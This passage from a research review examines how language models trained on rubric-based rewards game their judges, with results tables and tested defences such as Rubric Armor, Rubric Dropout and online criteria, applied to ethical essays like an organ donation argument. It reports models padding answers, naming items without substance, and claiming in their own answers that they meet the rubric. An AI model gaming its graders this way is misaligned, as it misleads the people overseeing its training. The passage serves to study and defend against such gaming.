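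The checklist had no criterion against needless tests, but a judge that read the same list and gave one overall score still penalized them. This is the best direct evidence that overall judgement can catch unlisted faults. ProRubric penalized needless tests through its failure clauses, but removing those clauses in training lowered appropriateness by only 2.3 points, about as much as it varies between runs.

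Dropping the key advice is more worrying, because it barely lowered any of the rewards. With the better rewards, padding mostly stopped raising the score, but including the most important recommendation did little to raise it. A judge of arguments would have to give more credit to an argument that includes the main reason.

### How far the scoring rule explains the damage

The researchers blame the weighted sum, while Mahmoud and colleagues had blamed criteria missing from the rubric. One of the new experiments supports both explanations, because a better list and a better scoring rule each helped, and helped more together. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, that the response should answer what was asked, stay in scope and suit the person asking. This raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping achieved. With the extra criterion,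 ProRubric reached 43.1 and the single overall score 44.1. The researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method, because it covers almost the same things as the physicians' criteria used in the test.

None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's 54.1. ProRubric still adds up its group scores, so a model can gain by covering more groups, and the ProRubric model's answers averaged 9,800 characters against the untrained model's 3,000. In blind comparisons without a rubric, the untrained model beat the ProRubric model in 33% of decided pairs with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as judge and in 80% with GPT-5.6-luna. The untrained model is not ideal either, since it scored well on appropriateness partly by giving cautious answers that met few of the specific criteria.

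Lighter use of rubric scores did not cause this damage. When the researchers trained the same model to imitate ready-made responses, each the highest-scoring of six on the rubric, appropriateness rose to 66.3. This may be because the responses were better than anything the small model could write, but the result also fits the earlier point that a score can be good enough for choosing among a few drafts and still fail as a training target.

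No model in this study was trained on an overall score given without a checklist. Gunjal and colleagues trained one that way, but tested it only with checklists and multiple-choice questions. The evidence therefore favours a single score from a judge that has read a specific checklist over a sum of separate verdicts. It is unknown whether a judge without a checklist would withstand optimization better or worse than either.

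### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

The harm from training on a weighted sum varied by domain. The researchers trained a model for each of four domains, and two judges who saw no rubric compared each model's answers with the untrained model's. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored the answers on four general criteria: answering the main request first, fitting the user's situation, leaving out unhelpful or repeated material, and separating supported claims from uncertain ones.

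| Domain | Untrained model preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained model preferred, GPT-5.6-luna | Change on the four general criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% | −28.9 |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% | −11.2 |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% | −7.1 |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% | +16.0 |

The percentages leave out ties and pairs on which a judge's verdict changed when the order was reversed. Both judges preferred the untrained model in medicine and the trained one in dialogue and writing, but they disagreed on science. GPT-5.6-luna was close to even on dialogue.

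The disagreement in science shows a weakness of overall judgement. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model's answer in 262 of 300 pairs. When the same judge checked the winning answers for repetition and unhelpful material, at most 1% passed, compared with 35% to 42% of the untrained model's answers. The judge could detect the padding, but completeness outweighed it in the overall comparison. An overall verdict can therefore let one quality compensate for another, as a weighted sum can, but without showing the weights.

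Results differed between domains partly because the criteria rewarded different things. In medicine, naming an item without analysing it raised the score 32% as much as adding real but unrequested substance did. The figure was 13% in dialogue, and there was no detectable gain in writing or science. Models trained on the science rubrics had to add real content, and they added too much. The researchers could not explain why writing improved. The rubrics differed in length and form as well as subject (science had 7.5 criteria per question, the others about 30), so four domains are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

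An ethical essay has something in common with each of the four. The comparison with writing is encouraging, but the writing tests included creative work, where more material may well improve a piece. In an argument, a sixth consideration can hide the one that matters. An ethical essay also resembles dialogue, because people often pose moral questions as requests for advice. The resemblance to medicine is the most troubling, because one failure can ruin the whole text. A neat structure does not make up for never supporting the conclusion, just as advice about fluids does not make up for missing an emergency.

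The wording of the rubric probably matters more than any of these resemblances. Items that only require a mention can be gamed in the same way as the medical ones. A model trained on items that require an explanation may write too much, but it can't earn credit just by naming a consideration. Before training begins, a developer can test which case applies by adding the bare phrase "questions of bodily autonomy" to a few hundred essays and checking whether their scores rise.

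### Conjunction and the organ donation checklist

Suppose a developer sorts the five items of the organ donation checklist into two groups. The first, worth 3 points, contains the conclusion, the two relevant reasons and the statement of why they suffice. The second, worth 2 points, contains the objection and the reply. The judge is still the lenient one that gave Version B full marks. "Version A, completed" includes the sentence added earlier to say why the reasons suffice.

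| Scoring rule | Version A | Version A, completed | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two groups | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All five must hold | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two groups with failure clauses | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping alone makes the scoring worse. It halves the score of an honest essay with one gap but doesn't change the scores of the two bad essays, because it lowers a score only when the judge marks a criterion as unmet, and this judge marks every criterion in Versions B and C as met. Requiring all the criteria in a group to be met stops an essay from making up for a failed criterion with points from others, but it doesn't correct for a lenient judge or an incomplete list.

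The last row adds two failure clauses. The first group earns nothing if the reasons would support an opt-in rule equally well or rest on an invented figure, and the second earns nothing if the essay never states whether silence can count as consent. These clauses rank the essays correctly, provided the judge can recognise an invented figure. But they were based on known faults in Versions B and C, and the second requires every essay to address one particular objection. Someone who thinks family distress is the harder problem would have written a different clause.

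Conjunction also treats good arguments badly when they don't have the expected shape. Consider Version D:

> Organ donation should be opt-out. Some object that silence is not consent, but it isn't refusal either, so an opt-in rule also decides for people who never said what they wanted. Since every rule has to decide for them, we should ask which mistake is worse, and a patient can die when we bury an organ that its owner would have given.

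Version D makes a single argument, which is mostly an answer to the objection. Many readers would find it stronger than Version A. Because it lacks a second independent reason, it scores 4 under the plain sum and only 2 with the two groups, while Version B keeps its 5 unless a failure clause applies. Johnson and Blair's theory requires an argument to meet all three criteria of relevance, sufficiency and acceptability, but it does not require two reasons. A developer who groups items of that kind turns a rule of thumb into a condition for passing.

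Mistakes by the judge multiply in the same way. Asgari and colleagues point out that if each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct texts, only about 60% of correct texts will pass all ten, although no single check looks faulty. They saw a larger effect with answers and summaries that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. The judge passed 81% of the faithful ones when it gave a plain overall verdict, but only 41% when ten checks all had to hold. When it read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75%. Many of the wrongly failed answers had drawn modest inferences across several passages, which the human annotators accepted but the checks forbade. Unusual moral arguments would face the same risk, since they often depend on a connection that the rubric's writer did not foresee.

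Loosening the rule to allow a single failure raised the share of correct reports that passed one set of security checks from 5.6% to 69.4%. On the organ donation checklist, the same change would let Version D and the original Version A pass, but also an essay whose only failure is that its reasons don't support its conclusion.

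## Which defences against rubric gaming have been tested?

A stronger judge gives less undeserved credit, and conjunctive grouping stops easy points from offsetting a failed criterion, but neither adds criteria that the rubric is missing. Other defences therefore change the criteria. Researchers have repaired them before training, varied or extended them during training, and added new ones to counter particular tricks.

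### Repairing the rubric before training

Tkachenko and colleagues used weak answers that pass a rubric to find its gaps. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, turn that search into a loop:

1. An attacker model writes an answer meant to meet every criterion while failing the task, and states what is wrong with it.
2. A judge checks that the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which sees neither the rubric nor the scores, checks that the stated fault is real and serious.
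4. A repair model revises the rubric. The revision stands only if the weak answer now loses marks and a reviewer model finds the other valid criteria intact.

The loop runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision. In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name, and the repaired one also checks the location.

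The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of response pairs in which the better response was known. Rubrics written from the prompt alone identified it 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for the best earlier method and 77.1% for Rubric Armor. Longer rubrics don't explain the gain, since on one benchmark the average rubric grew only from 4.36 to 4.66 criteria. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker described possible faults instead of writing out a bad answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that met the rubric without trying to make them bad.

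The gains were largest in knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, at 9 to 13 points. They were only about 4 points on the two chat sets, which are closer to moral argument.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on 2,000 real chatbot queries. Their rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including all those that controlled for length or style, which they call indirect evidence that the method reduces gaming. But the runs lasted only about 47 updates (three passes through the queries in batches of 128), and in the dropout experiments described below, quality started to fall only after about 200. The same model also served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a fault it couldn't detect would survive every round.

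Zhang and colleagues start from good answers that the rubric can't tell apart. In the standard mathematical account, training multiplies the probability of a response with reward r by a factor proportional to e^(r/β), where a smaller β means heavier optimization. If β is 0.1, the factor for a response with a reward of 1.0 is 148 times as large as for one with a reward of 0.5. Mistakes among the highest-scoring responses therefore matter most. The researchers calculated that a reward that ranked only the top tenth of responses correctly would come close to the ideal result under moderate optimization.

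Their method takes the two answers that score highest on the current rubric, asks GPT-4.1 what distinguishes them, and turns the difference into new or revised criteria. It then repeats the process with the new rubric. In one medical example, two answers had tied at 18 points out of 20. Both diagnosed a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, but only one called for urgent imaging to confirm it. The refined rubric required the imaging, and the answers then scored 25 and 22 points.

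The table shows how often models trained on each kind of rubric beat a fixed opponent, Qwen3-8B. "Good" answers came from a weaker model than "excellent" ones.

| Rubric used in training | General prompts | Health | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 31.3% | 21.7% | 37.2% |
| Refined with one pair of good answers | 33.5% | 22.4% | 39.1% |
| Refined with one pair of excellent answers | 36.8% | 26.5% | 42.2% |
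| Refined with four excellent pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 48.9% |
| Refined with four excellent pairs from a pool of 16 models | 39.7% | 34.4% | 49.6% |

In longer runs on health and finance, models trained on the unrefined rubrics peaked early and declined quickly. The most refined rubrics delayed the decline until late in training but did not prevent it. Even these rubrics matched the reference judge on only 47.9% of pairs of strong answers, up from 40.3% for the unrefined ones. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 both write the rubrics and judge the contests to keep disagreements between writer and judge out of the results, but such disagreements are normal in ethics.

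### Varying the rubric during training

A criterion that pays out at every step gives a model a fixed target. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, remove a random part of each rubric at every training step and compute the reward from the rest:

$$\tilde r = \frac{\sum_j m_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j m_j w_j}$$

Here m_j is 1 if criterion j is kept and 0 if it is dropped. At least three criteria are always kept, and all sixteen drafts for a prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable.

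Dropout doesn't change which drafts lead on average, but it makes some leads less reliable. Suppose each criterion has a 50% chance of dropping out. One draft leads its group by 3 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of three. Both leads average 1.5 points, but the first is always 3 or 0, while the second varies less. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less steady reward than a broad improvement. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as intuition rather than an established mechanism.

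Dropping criteria does not stop Version B of the organ donation argument from getting full marks under the lenient judge, because it meets all five.

The experiments used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference judge, on test prompts with different rubrics from those in training. These are the results for the largest model, Qwen3-8B:

| Domain | Criteria dropped | Reference score, peak | Reference score, steps 400–600 | Criteria that only the training judge passed |
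|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 40.4% |
| Medicine | About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 38.9% |
| Medicine | About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 37.2% |
| Science | None | 67.5 | 50.4 | 37.3% |
| Science | About 30% | 69.4 | 56.8 | 29.8% |
| Science | About 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 | 29.5% |

Dropout barely changed peak quality but slowed the later decline. In science, quality still fell by 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. In medicine, dropping about 60% of the criteria gave a worse result than dropping none, perhaps because too little of the rubric remained.

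The medical gains may be mostly noise. Nearly every setting had a single run, but the researchers ran the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with 50% dropout. It scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in the other, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The paper's largest medical gain, 3 points, comes from the better run. The science gains are less likely to be noise, since both dropout rates improved the 8-billion-parameter model by more than 6 points.

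A rubric may also repeat one requirement across several criteria. If three criteria all require opposing views, and each is dropped independently with a 50% chance, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout removes similarly worded criteria together. Yang, Guo and colleagues report that it beat ordinary dropout in both domains at every model size, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain comes from the medical model with repeated runs, but ordinary dropout scored higher in the earlier pair of runs for that model, 26.2 to 25.1.

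### Adding criteria as the model changes

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that adds missing criteria during training, which dropout can't do. For each prompt, a language model compares eight pairs of responses, each with one from the current model and one from an earlier version. It writes criteria for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and about eight new criteria remain after duplicates are merged. Some directly counter gaming, such as a requirement that responses avoid "over-enumeration".

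Rezaei and colleagues prove that the error in each training update is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. The proof assumes that true quality is itself a weighted sum, so it doesn't cover compensation.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics. AlpacaEval measures how often a model's answers beat those of a reference model, with or without a correction for length.

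| Reward used in training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 30.0% | 28.2% |
| Fixed rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% |
| Fixed rubrics plus the same general criteria for every prompt | 44.4% | 30.3% |
| Online, compared with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% |
| Online, compared with the model one step earlier | 55.0% | 30.4% |

The whole gain from fixed rubrics disappears after the correction, so those models may have won mainly by writing more. Online criteria still outperform fixed rubrics, but by 2 to 4 points instead of 8 or 9. These benchmark results don't measure how much of the reward was undeserved.

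*CARE* (2026) separates loopholes in existing criteria, which call for rewriting, from behaviour that no criterion covers, which calls for a new criterion. It makes this distinction because new criteria won't help much if an existing one is flawed. It looks for gaming by comparing a response with an anchor response that has a similar score. If the response is much worse than the anchor despite the similar score, the rubric needs repair.

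### Criteria against self-praise

Some tricks are common enough for a defence to target directly. Rezaei and colleagues report that Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, saw models learn to praise their own answers. A response might open by claiming that its advice is the most relevant, and the judge would often accept the claim.

One remedy is to add a criterion that penalizes such claims. *AdvancedIF* (2025) trains models to follow complex instructions by generating rubrics, training a judge to apply them, and using the judge's verdicts as the reward. According to Yang, Guo and colleagues, the method also adds a fixed set of criteria against known failures to each rubric. These criteria can cover only the tricks their writers know about.

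Another defence is to make the judge quote evidence for its scores. Wang and colleagues trained a small model that learned to claim its answers met the rubric, and eventually all eight answers to a prompt got full marks 41.2% of the time. The model's score halved in a regrading that required the judge to quote supporting lines from the answer for each criterion about content. Wang and colleagues used the stricter scores to measure gaming but did not train a model on them.

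Requiring a judge to quote the text that supports its score is better at exposing missing content than empty content. For example, a judge asked why Version B's reasons suffice could quote "because they address both the practical and the ethical side of the question" and still give the point.

The tested defences differ in what they address and what they cost:

| Defence | Source of divergence it addresses | Extra cost |
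|---|---|---|
| Rubric Armor | Incomplete rubric, including vague criteria | Several rounds of model calls per rubric, once |
| Comparing excellent answers | Incomplete rubric, where the best answers tie | Answers from strong models and up to four comparisons per prompt, once |
| Rubric Dropout | Judge error that a model can exploit at every step | No extra judge calls |
| Online elicitation | Incomplete rubric, including new tricks | Eight comparisons each time a prompt comes up in training |
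| Criteria against self-praise | Judge error, for that trick | Writing the criteria and grading a few more items |

All of these defences keep the weighted sum or a plain average, so an essay can still make up for weak support with easy points. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) instead combines scores in a hierarchy that treats critical violations separately. To limit judge error, it also has programs check whatever criteria they can and shows the judge only the context each criterion needs. Few criteria for a moral argument are simple enough for a program to check.

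### What ethical arguments would require

No published study appears to have tested these defences on moral arguments, so how well they would work there can only be inferred.

Rubric Armor depends on a quality judge that can tell whether a fault is serious. Almost anyone would confirm that the figure of nine in ten in Version C is invented. But whether ignoring consent is a serious fault depends partly on one's views on consent, so with a single judge, one model's opinion would end up in the rubric. A developer could instead use two quality judges, instructed to argue for opposite sides, and accept only the faults that both confirm. Supporters of the opt-out rule might well agree that an essay should discuss whether silence is consent, even if they think the answer is easy, but they would not agree to a criterion that requires a particular answer. Running the attack on essays for the opt-in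 rule as well would help show whether the repaired rubric favours one conclusion.

Comparing excellent answers is harder to apply to arguments, because someone has to know which answers are excellent. Zhang and colleagues hand-picked general prompts that had an objectively better response and left out open-ended ones, a rule that would exclude most ethical questions. One expert might prefer Version D because it confronts the consent objection, while another prefers the completed Version A for its practical safeguards. Turning either preference into a criterion would take a side without justifying it. The developer could use only pairs on which experts agree, but a small panel can agree by chance. Three experts choosing at random would all agree on about a quarter of the pairs, and five would all agree on about 6%. Both essays in a pair should also defend the same conclusion, or an expert's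 preference for one conclusion may be mistaken for a judgement of the argument.

Online elicitation is also limited because its instructions allow only criteria based on something in one of the two responses. If no draft mentions consent, no criterion about consent will appear. It could also make a bad trend worse. As training made the moral arguments in De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues' work more commanding, a model comparing old and new drafts might have counted the firmer tone as an improvement and written a criterion for it. People would need to read at least a sample of the new criteria.

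Dropout is the easiest of these defences to try because it requires no agreement about what counts as excellent. But Yang, Guo and colleagues found that its gains came mostly from prompt-specific criteria, which a generic argument checklist lacks. A rubric for arguments about organ donation, for example, would need criteria on consent, unregistered donors and the family's role before dropping some of them could help much.

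### The cost of blind reading by experts

At intervals during training, experts could also compare the current model's essays with essays from before training, without knowing which are which. The essays in each comparison would answer the same question and defend the same conclusion. This could reveal damage from any of the three sources of divergence, though it would not show which source was responsible.

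Zhang and colleagues describe periodic human feedback as costly and slow but give no figures. As a rough estimate, if three experts each compared 50 pairs at ten minutes a pair, one round of comparisons would take 25 hours in total. A round every 100 steps in a 600-step run would take 150 hours, or $15,000 at $100 an hour. A serious project could manage that, though it would cost far more than dropout. It could not replace the model in online elicitation with people, because three passes through 1,500 prompts with eight comparisons per prompt would require 36,000 comparisons, or 6,000 hours at the same pace.

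Fifty pairs are enough to detect only large changes. If the two models were equally good, the earlier one would usually win between 36% and 64% of pairs. The panel's 78.4% preference for the untrained model in the strong-judge medical run is well outside that range, but a 55% preference would be within it. Even 200 pairs, which would take 100 hours per reading, would leave a margin of about 7 points either way. The self-internalization gap could help a developer decide when a reading is worthwhile, but it can't detect faults that the rubric omits.

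If readers who accept presumed consent prefer the later essays and those who reject it prefer the earlier ones, a majority vote would hide that training had moved the model towards one side. The developer should therefore report each group's preferences separately, which requires more readers than reporting an average.
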